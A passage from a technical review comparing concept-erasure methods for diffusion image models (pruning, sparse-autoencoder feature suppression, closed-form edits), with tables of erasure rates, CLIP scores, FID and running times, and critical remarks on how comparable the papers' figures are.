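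The procedure needs no gradient training, but its settings do need tuning. Chavhan and colleagues chose ten steps by inspecting sample images for Van Gogh and parachutes. The method missed some of the weights behind the concept with too few steps, and the images visibly deteriorated with more than ten. They used $k = 2$ for styles and objects, and $k = 1$ with nine steps for nudity, after comparing erasure with retention at different values.

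When $k = 2$, each step can mark at most 2% of a row, but the union across steps can be larger. Pruning deleted between 1% and 3% of the weights in the matrices it could target. That is about 0.12% of the whole model, or roughly a million weights if the total is the U-Net's 860 million.

### Why the second feed-forward matrix?

Chavhan and colleagues also applied their scoring rule to other parts of the model. Pruning the key matrices in cross-attention distorted objects and textures so visibly that the researchers did not measure erasure there. The table shows their results for the other parts. The numbers for objects are averages over parachutes, English springers, French horns and tenches.

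| Pruned part | Recognition of the removed object | Recognition of other objects | Reduction in nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrix | 2.2% | 82.8% | 94.1% |
| First feed-forward matrix | 32.8% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Value matrices in cross-attention | 29.4% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| Feed-forward layers of the text encoder | 24.0% | 62.9% | 9.1% |

The second feed-forward matrix did best on all three measures. Its inputs also differed more between target and reference prompts than the other matrices' inputs did, which gives the score a clearer signal. However, the style and nudity tests used $k = 2$ at every site. That value came from tuning on the second feed-forward matrix, so other sites might do somewhat better with their own settings.

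Pruning gives a weak result on value matrices, even though closed-form edits succeed there, because every entry it can delete is shared by many words.

### Results for artistic styles

Chavhan and colleagues removed Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. For each artist, they used ChatGPT to generate 50 prompts, each containing a painting's title and the artist's name. They used CLIP scores to measure how well the images matched these prompts, with a lower score suggesting stronger removal. They then tested the same models on 30,000 COCO captions. They compared their method with others, including Selective Amnesia, a slower fine-tuning method.

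| Model | CLIP score, artist prompts | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.1 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 30.7 | 15.9 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 31.3 | 15.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.4 | 31.3 | 17.5 |
| MACE | 28.2 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Selective Amnesia | 27.1 | 31.3 | 14.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 29.9 | 16.9 |

ConceptPrune removed the most, but its loss of general performance is among the larger ones in the table. Its COCO score fell from 31.3 to 29.9, although Chavhan and colleagues write that their method does not compromise performance on unrelated concepts. In UCE's own tests, removing 100 artists in a single edit lowered the COCO score from 31.3 to 30.1. The two papers may have generated their images differently, but pruning one artist seems to lower the score on everyday captions about as much as removing a hundred with a closed-form edit. Selective Amnesia came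 within 0.2 points of ConceptPrune on the artist prompts, and its COCO score barely changed.

The artist score falls whenever an image stops matching its prompt, whether it loses the artist's style or the painting's subject. A model that damages images in general would therefore also score well on removal, which makes the loss on COCO more important.

Results also varied between artists, which the average does not show. Chavhan and colleagues counted how often the edited model's image matched its prompt less well than the original model's image did. The share was 100% for Monet and Picasso but 84% for Van Gogh. Selective Amnesia and Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method, both reached 96% for Van Gogh.

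They also checked how erasing Van Gogh affected prompts for the other four artists. ConceptPrune's average CLIP score was 30.2, about the same as UCE's 30.3 and higher than Concept Ablation's 28.9, even though pruning did worse than UCE on everyday captions. They give no score for the unedited model on these prompts, so we can rank the methods but can't tell how much each one changed the score.

### Results for nudity and objects

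On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the pruned model produced nudity for 47, compared with 796 for the original, a reduction of 94.1%. Chavhan and colleagues report reductions of 88% for ESD and 85.6% for UCE, far above the 64% for ESD-u and 49% for UCE that UCE's developers had measured on the same prompts. The baseline is also uncertain, because 796 matches the figure published with ESD for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while ConceptPrune's nudity test used version 1.5. A drop to 47 would be large against any plausible baseline, but ConceptPrune's lead over other methods is less certain. Chavhan and colleagues report no COCO scores for this model, so the effect of pruning on its general performance is unknown.

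The object experiments switched to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and repeated the Imagenette test used for ESD and UCE. After pruning, the classifier still recognised the removed class in 1.7% of images, an erasure rate of 98.3%, compared with 97.4% for UCE. Six of the ten classes disappeared completely. The weakest results were for parachutes (7% still recognisable) and churches (6%).

The preservation figure is harder to believe. The classifier recognised the other nine classes in 85.9% of the pruned models' images, while the published average for the unedited model is 78.2%. Deleting weights is unlikely to make a model that much better at drawing the other classes. Chavhan and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from earlier papers, so the gap more likely comes from a difference in how they generated or classified their own images. Their results also vary between experiments. After they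 removed the English springer, the classifier recognised the other classes in 80.1% of images in this test and 93.7% in the comparison of pruning sites.

They acknowledge that removing the English springer also removed a few related breeds. The test cannot show this damage because Imagenette contains only one dog. The prompt pairs may be partly responsible, since a feature that responds to all dogs will be more active for "an English springer in a garden" than for "a garden", and so meets the second condition. Pairing the springer with another dog would be a stricter test of which features are specific to the breed.

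### Other wordings and other uses

The feed-forward layer has no direct access to the prompt, so pruning should depend less on the wording of a request than editing a name's embedding does. If a synonym leads to similar image features, it relies on the same deleted weights. Chavhan and colleagues tested this with attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for optimised prompts, recovered Van Gogh's style in 2.4% of attempts against ConceptPrune and 94% against UCE. For nudity, the rates were 64.8% and 93.2%.

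Another attack, Concept Inversion, learns a new text embedding to bring the target back. Across four objects, the classifier recognised the target in 4.5% of ConceptPrune's images under this attack, compared with 71.7% of UCE's. However, the result for nudity shows that enough of a concept can survive pruning for an attack to recover it.

The same scoring rule can change an attribute of a picture instead of removing its subject. Chavhan and colleagues paired prompts for men with prompts for women to find the weights associated with one gender, then deleted them. Across 35 professions, this switched the apparent gender of the person in 87% of cases. The change required a larger deletion, with $k = 5$ and 20 denoising steps. For professions with a strong gender skew, the person sometimes vanished from the picture.

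ConceptPrune removes several concepts together by merging their masks, and *Forget-It-All* develops a separate masking method for that task.

### Individual weights and whole units

ConceptPrune deletes individual weights, each of which is a single connection, so it is a form of unstructured pruning. Structured pruning removes entire units, such as a feature, a channel, an attention head or a layer. Chavhan and colleagues call the deleted weights "skilled neurons", although a neuron usually means a whole unit with all its outgoing connections. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, also describe ConceptPrune as scoring individual weights.

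Each feature corresponds to a column of the matrix $W_2$. Structured pruning of the first feature in the example would zero its whole column. ConceptPrune zeroes only the weights in that column that rank near the top of their rows. If the feature's weight in another row were 0.05, its target score there would be 0.2, and ConceptPrune would probably keep it.

Engineers compressing a model often prefer structured pruning because removing a column makes the matrix smaller and faster to run on standard hardware, whereas scattered zeros leave its size unchanged. For concept erasure, the effect on the images matters more. Removing a column disconnects a feature completely, so it can no longer contribute to the target under any prompt, or to any other image that used it.

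### Whole channels compared with single weights

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*. They first used ESD to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop generating nudity, then looked for the channels whose activity had changed most. A channel is one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer computes across the image. ESD had made these channels less active, but optimised prompts made them active again. This suggests that fine-tuning had left intact much of what the model uses to draw the concept.

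Yang and colleagues switched off the most affected channel in each layer by setting it to zero, which made the removal stronger for both ordinary and optimised prompts. However, the FID on COCO captions worsened from 14.32 with ESD alone to 17.31. They suggest the channels also served other concepts, since a single unit may respond to something as general as a colour or material.

Their preferred method deletes individual weights and learns which ones to delete. It multiplies every weight by a mask value between 0 and 1,

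$$M = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta m}}$$

where $m$ is a trainable number that starts at 1 and $\eta$ is usually 10, so every mask value starts close to 1. Gradient descent then adjusts $m$ to minimise an existing fine-tuning loss, such as ESD's or Concept Ablation's, while the weights themselves stay frozen. After training, weights with a mask value of 0.5 or less become zero and the rest return to their original values. The result is a pruned model, but finding the mask takes gradient training, which ConceptPrune avoids.

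With ESD's loss, this procedure deleted about 0.0012% of the weights, roughly a hundredth of ConceptPrune's share. The FID was 13.60, compared with 14.64 for the unedited model. The erasure rate for nudity was 95% on ordinary prompts and 86% on prompts optimised with UnlearnDiffAtk, compared with 80% and 40% for ordinary ESD. Deleting scattered weights did less damage than deleting whole channels, but the channels were chosen by a simple ranking and the individual weights by the training loss, which may also explain some of the difference.

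The advantage was smaller for objects. On ordinary prompts, the learned mask removed tenches, parachutes, churches and garbage trucks at rates of 88% to 100%, about the same as UCE. Against optimised prompts, it usually did better than ESD but did worse than UCE in several cases.

Yang and colleagues also tried deleting the 10% of weights with the smallest magnitude, regardless of the concept, either before or after fine-tuning with ESD. Both versions removed the concept better than ESD alone, but not as well as the learned mask. Some of the benefit of pruning may therefore come from just having fewer connections, so a successful deletion does not prove that the deleted weights were specific to the target concept.

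### Learning to mask neurons in FLUX

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, mask whole neurons in FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that generates images in few steps. They also learn the mask by gradient descent, but judge it by the finished image instead of by the prediction at each denoising step:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|F_{\text{new}}(x_T, c) - F_{\text{old}}(x_T, \varnothing)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|F_{\text{new}}(x_T, b) - F_{\text{old}}(x_T, b)\|_2^2$$

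Here $F$ is the complete generation process from the starting noise $x_T$, $c$ is a prompt with the target, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $b$ is a benign prompt. The first term makes the masked model treat a request for the target like an empty prompt. The second term, weighted by $\beta = 0.01$, keeps benign images the same. Training takes 400 steps with 20 target prompts on a single data-centre graphics card.

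Researchers tried masking different parts of the network to remove nudity, then counted how many images still contained it and measured the FID on a set of web captions.

| Masked neurons | Images with nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64% | 40.4 |
| Attention | 34% | 43.4 |
| Feed-forward layers | 58% | 65.3 |
| Normalisation layers | 28% | 49.5 |
| Feed-forward and normalisation layers | 4% | 41.3 |

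The attention result comes closest to testing the removal of attention heads, although the mask acts on neurons and may not remove a whole head. Masking only the feed-forward layers worked worst, even though they were the best site for ConceptPrune in Stable Diffusion. Adding the normalisation layers improved both removal and image quality, which is surprising because allowing more deletions might be expected to do more harm. The outcome seems to depend on both where the model represents the concept and how well the training finds a mask.

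For five comic-book heroes, including Superman and Batman, a detector still found the target in 10% of images, compared with 81% for ESD. The method was much less effective for guns, knives and drugs, which remained in 43% of images. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute this to the objects' small size. The 1% result for art styles is less impressive than it looks because the original model produced a recognisable style in only 37% of images.

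The experiment masked whole neurons because a mask with an entry for each of the model's 12 billion weights would have been too large for the training program, which could use only one graphics card. The result shows that masking neurons can work in a large model, but not that neurons are better units to remove than single weights.

NeurErase is closer to ConceptPrune in what it targets. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, it identifies concept-related neurons in the value projections of cross-attention and switches them off during the early denoising steps. These neurons can still contribute to later steps, unlike the weights ConceptPrune deletes, which are missing from every step.

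### A single neuron in an added network

The neuron in *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) belongs to an added network rather than to the diffusion model, so the method is not the extreme case of structured pruning that the title suggests. The added network is a small sparse autoencoder, trained to rewrite the text encoder's internal vectors as combinations of 3,072 features, with only 32 active at a time. Each feature is one neuron and is meant to stand for a single idea, which ordinary neurons rarely do.

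To find the feature for nudity, He and colleagues write 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". A feature qualifies if it is active for the first prompt and completely inactive for the second. This is much stricter than ConceptPrune's second condition, which requires only more activity with the target. The stricter rule works because most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero for any given word. They then rank the remaining features by how often and how strongly they respond.

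During generation, the method subtracts the chosen feature's direction from the text representation before it reaches the U-Net. On the I2P prompts, this reduced the number of exposed body parts from 646 to 25. Subtracting the top 20 features lowered it to 17, so the first feature accounts for most of the effect. The CLIP score on COCO fell from 31.34 to 30.97, a smaller loss than ConceptPrune's for artistic styles. For violence, the share of flagged images fell only from 40.1% to 17.7%, and RECE did better, at 14.2%.

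The method does not change the diffusion model's weights, so it is an intervention during generation. *SAeUron* is similar, but it trains its autoencoder on the diffusion model's own activations over several denoising steps, then blocks the features that correspond to the target concept.

Finding a single feature for a concept may also take luck or extra training, even though the autoencoder is built to separate concepts. According to *SAEmnesia*, a concept usually spreads over many features, which is called feature splitting. *SAEmnesia* adds concept labels during training to tie each concept to a single neuron.

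## Can a concept's weights be separated from everything else?

Pruning removes a concept cleanly only if the deleted weights are necessary for drawing the concept and matter little for anything else. ConceptPrune's results cast doubt on the second condition, since deleting the weights for one painter lowered the model's scores on everyday captions. Removing many concepts at once is a harder test because every target adds to the deletions, and a weight that matters for several unrelated targets is unlikely to be specific to any of them.

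### How Forget-It-All scores a weight

*Forget-It-All*, a pruning method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is designed for this case. It targets the same feed-forward matrix as ConceptPrune and also deletes single weights, although the paper calls them neurons. For the weight from feature $j$ to output $i$, it multiplies the Wanda score by a measure of agreement:

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2 \cdot \frac{|\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle|}{\|X_j\|_2\,\|Y_i\|_2}$$

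Here $X_j$ lists the feature's activation at every image position, and $Y_i$ lists the output at the same positions. The fraction is the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal.

Suppose two weights both have a Wanda score of 2. Across two image positions, one contributes $(2, 0)$ and the other $(0, 2)$. The remaining weights in the row add $(2, -2)$, so the output is $(4, 0)$. The weight that contributes $(2, 0)$ keeps its score of 2, but the other drops to 0 because the remaining weights cancel its contribution.

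The method then compares prompts that contain the target, such as "a golf ball on the table", with prompts for the scene alone, such as "a table". At each denoising step, the contrastive saliency of a weight is

$$S = \max(0,\; \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the weight's average scores with and without the target, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. If a weight averages 1.0 on plain scenes with a standard deviation of 0.3, it needs an average above 1.3 on the target to count at all. ConceptPrune has no such margin.

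The margin may matter less than the formula implies. With the default of ten sample images per concept, 1.9% of the edited model's images of ten removed objects were still recognisable. With one sample, which leaves no spread to subtract, only 2.7% were.

### Selection across time and layers

ConceptPrune deletes a weight that qualifies at any one of its chosen steps. *Forget-It-All* favours weights that matter throughout, by averaging two quantities over $T$ denoising steps:

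$$A = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_t \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[S_t > \tau_t]$$

The left half is the average saliency. The right half is the share of steps at which the weight's saliency is among the highest in its layer, usually the top 5%. A weight with a saliency of 2 at one step out of ten and 0 at the others has an average of 0.2 and a share of 0.1, so $A = 0.15$. A weight with a saliency of 0.2 at every step, always among the highest in its layer, has the same average but $A = 0.6$. The balance between the halves is somewhat arbitrary, because the share can't exceed 1 while saliency has no fixed scale.

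Finally, the method flags a weight for a target if $A$ ranks near the top both in the weight's row and in the whole layer. Using both rankings left the ten objects recognisable in 1.9% of images, against 2.4% for the row ranking alone and 2.8% for the layer ranking alone. This is strange because, at equal settings, the combined rule deletes only a subset of the weights that either ranking alone would delete. The differences are small enough that they may reflect noise or a change in settings.

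The cutoff also depends on the target, so the method needs some tuning even though it requires no gradient training. The cutoff is 0.7% for most objects but 3% for parachutes, golf balls and gas pumps, which were harder to remove.

### Weights that respond to most targets

The method flagged about 208,000 weights for the ten object classes in Imagenette, which include a fish, a church and a chain saw. Only about 43,000 of these weights, or a fifth, were flagged for more than one class, which supports the idea that concepts use different weights. But 1,348 were flagged for at least six classes. *Forget-It-All* calls such weights concept-agnostic and argues that they encode features useful for images in general.

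The method keeps any weight flagged for at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the targets and deletes all other flagged weights. The default for objects is $\alpha = 0.6$. The ablation compares thresholds by measuring how often a classifier recognised the ten removed objects and how well images matched COCO captions.

| Weights spared | Number spared | Recognition of the ten targets | CLIP score on COCO |
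|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| Flagged for at least 8 targets | 127 | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| Flagged for at least 6 targets | 1,348 | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| Flagged for at least 4 targets | 6,014 | 5.2% | 29.78 |

Sparing 127 weights recovered 0.8 points of the CLIP score and barely weakened removal. With 6,014 spared, all ten objects became 3.0 to 3.5 points more recognisable, which fits the view that these weights help to draw objects of all kinds.

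However, even the most generous threshold left the score 1.6 points below the unedited model's 31.42, because the method deleted weights that the rule classifies as specific. A weight flagged only for the English springer may well also help generate other dog breeds, which are not among the targets.

The rule finds shared weights by comparing the targets with each other, so the targets must differ. If all ten were dog breeds, it would spare the weights used to draw dogs and so preserve the concepts it was meant to remove. Artistic styles may be a mild case of this, since removing five painters worked well only with $\alpha$ at 0.8 or higher. With one target the rule fails completely, because every flagged weight is flagged for all the targets.

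### Results for ten objects at once

The main test removed all ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 together.

| Method | Recognition of the ten targets | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.3% | 31.42 |
| ESD | 38.6% | 30.12 |
| SalUn | 23.2% | 29.93 |
| UCE | 8.6% | 29.25 |
| ConceptPrune | 7.3% | 27.93 |
| *Forget-It-All* | 1.9% | 29.56 |

*Forget-It-All* did better than ConceptPrune in both columns. Much of the gain in removal came from golf balls. After ConceptPrune, 33.2% were still recognisable, compared with 4.8% after *Forget-It-All*, which used one of its higher cutoffs for them. The comparison with UCE is less secure, because UCE's developers got better results on both measures than this test did. When they removed the same ten classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 4.0% of images remained recognisable and the COCO score was 31.02.

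A second test removed five of the classes and checked the other five. Recognition of the removed classes fell to 2.1%. The classifier recognised the remaining five in about 76% of images, compared with about 72% for UCE and 53% for ConceptPrune. The unedited model averaged 94% on those five classes in the ten-object test, so even the best pruning result seems to involve a large loss. But part of the gap may come from the test itself, because MACE reached only 78% on the remaining classes even though it left its targets recognisable in 58% of images.

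Removing fewer targets did less damage. Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut the number of detected body parts from 743 to 32 and lowered the COCO score by only 0.16 points. Removing five painters from version 1.5 lowered the score by 0.8 points, and removing ten objects lowered it by 1.9. According to the paper, the practical limit is about 45 object classes, and image quality is expected to decline as the number of targets reaches the hundreds.

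### Switching off the neurons for Van Gogh and for dogs

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, tested the assumption more directly. They generated an image of a concept with Stable Diffusion 1.5, computed its CLIP score against the prompt, and used gradients to find the parts of cross-attention that affected the score most. They switched those parts off without further training.

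Mansi and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style by switching off 23 neurons, but this also changed unrelated images, such as those for the prompt "Realistic Man". When they switched off 14 neurons for "dog", the model still drew dogs. They conclude that the Van Gogh neurons also held information about other concepts, and that the information about dogs was spread across the network.

Deleting the 14 neurons was not enough to remove dogs, but deleting a larger set outside cross-attention might be. The evidence is a set of sample images without scores, and the method of choosing the neurons may explain part of the result. It doesn't compare the target with other prompts, so it can select neurons that matter for every image. The test also covered only cross-attention, where pruning works poorly. When *Forget-It-All* deleted weights from the value matrices instead of the feed-forward layers, its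 ten target objects remained recognisable in 73% of images. Larger deletions in the feed-forward layers do remove one breed of dog, the English springer.

It is also unclear what Mansi and colleagues counted. They define a neuron as a single weight in the query, key or value matrices, but describe the test as setting activations to zero, which would normally affect a whole unit.

Their other experiments show that concepts overlap even when training adjusts the weights more carefully. Fine-tuning the model to remove "dog", with no loss term to protect other concepts, also damaged images of cats but not of mountains or rocks. They used such a term when removing Van Gogh, then tested the model on 300 prompts for various objects in his style. The style score fell from 0.88 to 0.18, and the score for the requested objects fell from 0.93 to 0.82. They traced the drop in the object score to roses,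 trees and other natural subjects, which Van Gogh often painted.

### Masks chosen by gradients

One response is to let an optimiser find the weights instead of ranking them by activity, as Yang and colleagues did in 2024 with their trainable pruning mask. After they deleted very few weights to remove Van Gogh, a style classifier no longer detected his style in images from any of 50 test prompts. The pruned model's FID on COCO captions was 15.08, about the same as the 15.01 for ordinary ESD and slightly worse than the original model's 14.64.

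Which weights Yang and colleagues deleted depended on where they let the mask act. To remove Van Gogh, they restricted the mask to cross-attention, and most deletions fell in the value matrices. To remove the tench, they excluded cross-attention, and most deletions fell in other attention weights, the layers that carry data into and out of the attention blocks, and the feed-forward layers. ConceptPrune also removes Van Gogh, but it deletes far more weights, none of them in the value matrices. Deleting different sets of weights can therefore stop the model from drawing the same concept. This suggests that a successful deletion interrupts a process that runs through many layers, and may not remove the place where the model stores the concept.

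A softer compromise uses the mask to decide which weights training may change, without setting any to zero. SalUn chooses such a mask once, before it starts. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Memory*, keep revising it:

1. A warm-up phase adds up the gradients of the erasure loss for each weight, and the weights with the largest totals enter the mask.
2. Training changes only the weights in the mask. The loss moves the target toward a broader category, such as from "tench" to "fish".
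3. At intervals, the method drops some weights from the mask and replaces them with outside weights that have large accumulated gradients. It replaces fewer as training goes on.
4. When the user removes another concept, the previous version of the model serves as a teacher, which helps to keep earlier targets from returning.

After ten objects were removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier still recognised them in 8.4% of images with the changing mask and 17.5% with a fixed one. When three objects were removed, the figures were 9.3% and 19.4%. The weights that matter for a concept apparently shift as training alters the model, and Mansi and colleagues found the same when they recomputed their set of neurons after every step. A ranking made on the original model, such as ConceptPrune's, can't reflect these shifts.

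The size of the mask involves the familiar trade-off between removing the target concepts and preserving the model's other abilities. Li, Xiao and colleagues got their main result with a mask over half of the cross-attention weights, which gave a CLIP score of 26.4. When they extended the mask to the whole U-Net, recognition of the targets fell to 0.1%, but the CLIP score also fell, to 19.9.

### OrthoEraser's coupled neurons

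Because features overlap, another approach removes only the part of the target that doesn't overlap with anything worth keeping. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this to activations during generation, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Like He and colleagues' single-neuron method, it uses a sparse autoencoder.

They first find the features that respond most to nudity. To see which benign features depend on them, they subtract the nudity features from the activation vector $h$, pass the result through the autoencoder again, and record how much every other feature has changed. The features that change most are the coupled neurons. If $P$ projects onto the directions of the coupled neurons and $d$ is the combined direction of the nudity features, the edit is

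$$\tilde h = h - \lambda\,(I - P)\,d$$

This is the idea behind Double Projections, applied to an activation instead of a text embedding. With the vectors from that method's example, $d = (1, 0)$ and a single coupled direction of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the part to subtract is again $(0.64, -0.48)$. Subtracting it from an activation of $(1, 0)$ gives $(0.36, 0.48)$. The component along the coupled direction is still 0.6, but the component along $d$ falls only from 1 to 0.36, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 1.56 to bring it to zero. Shi and colleagues use $\lambda = 3$. Lower values left some nudity in the images, and higher values changed the images' general content.

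They tested which features matter by suppressing different groups in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counting exposed body parts on the I2P prompts.

| Features suppressed | Exposed body parts | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 |
| Random features | 598 | – |
| Coupled neurons only | 604 | 29.95 |
| Nudity features, directly | 17 | 30.87 |
| Nudity features, without the coupled directions | 5 | 31.33 |

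Suppressing the coupled neurons reduced nudity no more than suppressing random features did, but it harmed ordinary images. The coupled neurons therefore seem benign, so protecting them makes sense. This is good evidence that an autoencoder's features can separate a concept better than the model's own weights, at least for nudity. For violence, the share of flagged images fell only from 40.1% to 15.6%.

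It is harder to tell how much the projection itself contributes. The figures for direct suppression are identical to those Shi and colleagues list for He and colleagues' method, so the two rows may differ in more than the projection. Shi and colleagues also report an FID of 1.15, against 22.87 for UCE, and describe FID as a comparison with the original model's images. Gong and colleagues made that comparison for UCE and got 1.82, so the FIDs listed for the older methods may use a different reference, such as real photographs.

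### Why compression doesn't remove concepts

Pruning a model to make it smaller tends to leave unwanted concepts intact if the model draws them well, because this kind of pruning deletes the parts that matter least to the output. Developers then usually repair the smaller model by distillation, which trains it to reproduce the original's outputs and internal features. This can also pass on the original's unwanted abilities.

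In *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024) pruned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 80% of its computation and repaired it by distillation on COCO images. They then tested it with 50 prompts each for Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso.

| Model | CLIP score, artist prompts | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.4 | 31.6 | 15.1 |
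| Compressed | 34.3 | 29.4 | 22.2 |
| Compressed, then ConceptPrune | 30.0 | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| Compression repair and erasure combined | 26.3 | 29.2 | 22.2 |

Compression lowered the score on everyday captions by 2.2 points, but the model kept the artists' styles almost intact, even though the repair used photographs of everyday scenes.

Without any erasure step, the compressed model produced less explicit content than the original. The cause is uncertain, but repairing the model on images without nudity may have contributed. The compression did not target nudity, so a developer could not rely on it to have the same effect on another concept.

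The last row of the table comes from a method that alternates between repair and erasure, with 20 repair steps for every step that pushes the model away from the artists. Shirkavand and colleagues argue that repairing a model and then erasing from it is worse, because the erasure undoes some of the repair. Their results fit this argument, since ConceptPrune raised the compressed model's FID by 5.7, while the alternating method removed more of the styles and left the FID almost unchanged.

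### Is pruning permanent?

Chavhan and colleagues argue that ConceptPrune removes a concept permanently because it deletes the weights that produce it. They say many other methods only redirect the concept's name, so a different prompt can still reach what the model has learned. Unlike a filter, the deletion is also part of the released model. Yang and colleagues similarly prefer deletion to fine-tuning because a weight of zero contributes nothing, whatever the prompt. ConceptPrune's strong results against optimised prompts for Van Gogh support this argument, although the same attack still recovered nudity in most attempts. A study presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026 found that people with a pruned model's released weights can recover the concepts that pruning was meant to remove.

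## How much faster and steadier are these edits than fine-tuning?

Closed-form editing is far faster than fine-tuning. On the same graphics card, UCE removes a concept in about four seconds, while ESD needs almost an hour. Claims about stability are harder to judge because the word can mean that an edit gives the same result every time, that the model keeps its quality as the list of targets grows, or that it still works after a series of separate edits.

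### One concept on one graphics card

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) measured the computing resources needed to remove one concept in *Erasing More Than Intended*, using an NVIDIA A100 data-centre card with 40 GB of memory. Two of the four methods they tested, Receler and AdvUnlearn, fine-tune the model and also train it against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
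|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 seconds | 5.9 GB |
| ESD | 53 minutes | 9.4 GB |
| Receler | 59 minutes | 15.6 GB |
| AdvUnlearn | 66 minutes | 29.0 GB |

UCE was about 730 times as fast as ESD. It also needed the least memory of the four methods. Much of that memory probably held the model itself, since the U-Net's 860 million parameters take up 3.4 GB at four bytes each. Fine-tuning also has to store gradients and intermediate results. With these settings, an 8 GB consumer graphics card could run UCE but none of the other three.

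Other measurements confirm the gap, but its size varies. When Li and colleagues removed nudity, UCE took 1.2 seconds, RECE 1.5 and SPEED 3.6, while Receler took 5,560 seconds and AdvUnlearn 15,860. AdvUnlearn's 4.4 hours is four times as long as Amara and colleagues measured for the same method, so the speed ratio between two methods depends heavily on the hardware and settings.

### A hundred concepts

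The gap widens when a developer removes many concepts at once. Li and colleagues timed the removal of 10 celebrities and of 100. The last column shows the average time added per extra celebrity, which is the difference between the two times divided by 90.

| Method | 10 celebrities | 100 celebrities | Each extra celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 1.5 s | 2.1 s | 0.007 s |
| SPEED | 3.8 s | 5.0 s | 0.013 s |
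| RECE | 2.5 s | 11.0 s | 0.09 s |
| MACE | 207 s | 1,736 s | 17 s |
| Concept Ablation | 900 s | 9,000 s | 90 s |

UCE's running time hardly grows with the number of targets because the matrix it inverts is always 768 by 768, and each extra target only adds one product $cc^T$ to that matrix. Double Projections works with matrices of similar size, so it should also finish in seconds. RECE slows down more because it searches for new embeddings for every target, and so does Concept Ablation because it has to train on every target.

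Sun and colleagues report that Orthogonal Concept Erasure removes 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one A100. Their times for UCE and SPEED match those of Li and colleagues to a tenth of a second at every list size, so Sun and colleagues probably copied these times. If so, their method's 0.7-second lead over SPEED may only reflect different hardware. The two papers' times for MACE are also close, but RECE took 25 seconds instead of 11, and Concept Ablation took 5,400 instead of 9,000.

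The most quoted figure, SPEED's 350-fold speedup, comes from comparing its 5 seconds with MACE's 29 minutes. Some fine-tuning is much faster than MACE. Sun and colleagues report that Forget-Me-Not took 53 seconds to remove 100 celebrities, although the celebrities were still recognisable in 51% of the images.

ESD's listed time is 30 minutes for 100 celebrities, or 18 seconds each. That is hard to reconcile with the 53 minutes that one concept took on the same type of card. If the longer run used ESD's standard 1,000 training steps, each step took about 3.2 seconds. At that speed, 30 minutes would allow about 560 steps, fewer than six per celebrity. A faster implementation could explain part of the difference, but tests with many targets may also give fine-tuning so little training that it looks quicker and weaker than it would be in normal use.

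### What the headline times leave out

The time reported for a closed-form edit usually covers only the calculation of the new weights. Gandikota and colleagues state that UCE takes less than a minute once the desired keys and values are known. For erasure, those come directly from the anchor, but for debiasing, the algorithm has to generate and classify images before every pass.

Someone also has to assemble the preserve set. To protect fictional characters, Li and colleagues scraped Wikipedia's category pages and kept the 1,352 characters whose pages had at least 500,000 views over four years. Sun and colleagues note that SPEED's published times leave out the preprocessing of these sets. They say their own method needs no such preprocessing, but it relies on a summary of COCO captions that takes three seconds to compute in advance. Those three seconds matter little, because a developer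 can reuse the summary for every later edit.

Methods that use the model's activations need more computation before the edit, because they must generate images first. With its default settings for Pikachu, CASE runs 60 prompts from ten starting latents for ten denoising steps each, a total of 6,000 steps, which is as many as 120 ordinary images need. ConceptPrune generates 40 images for an artistic style, and *Forget-It-All* uses ten sample images per concept. None of this involves gradients, so these methods probably still need much less computation than an hour of fine-tuning. Pruning methods that learn their masks need gradient training and lose much of the advantage.

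Checking an edited model can take far more computation than editing it. For each edited model in the celebrity test, Li and colleagues generated 500 images of erased people, 500 of preserved people and 1,000 from everyday captions. At 20 denoising steps per image, the evaluation took 40,000 steps, while the edit needed none. A developer who checks every model this carefully will save a smaller share of the total time than the headline figures suggest.

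### Settings that still need tuning

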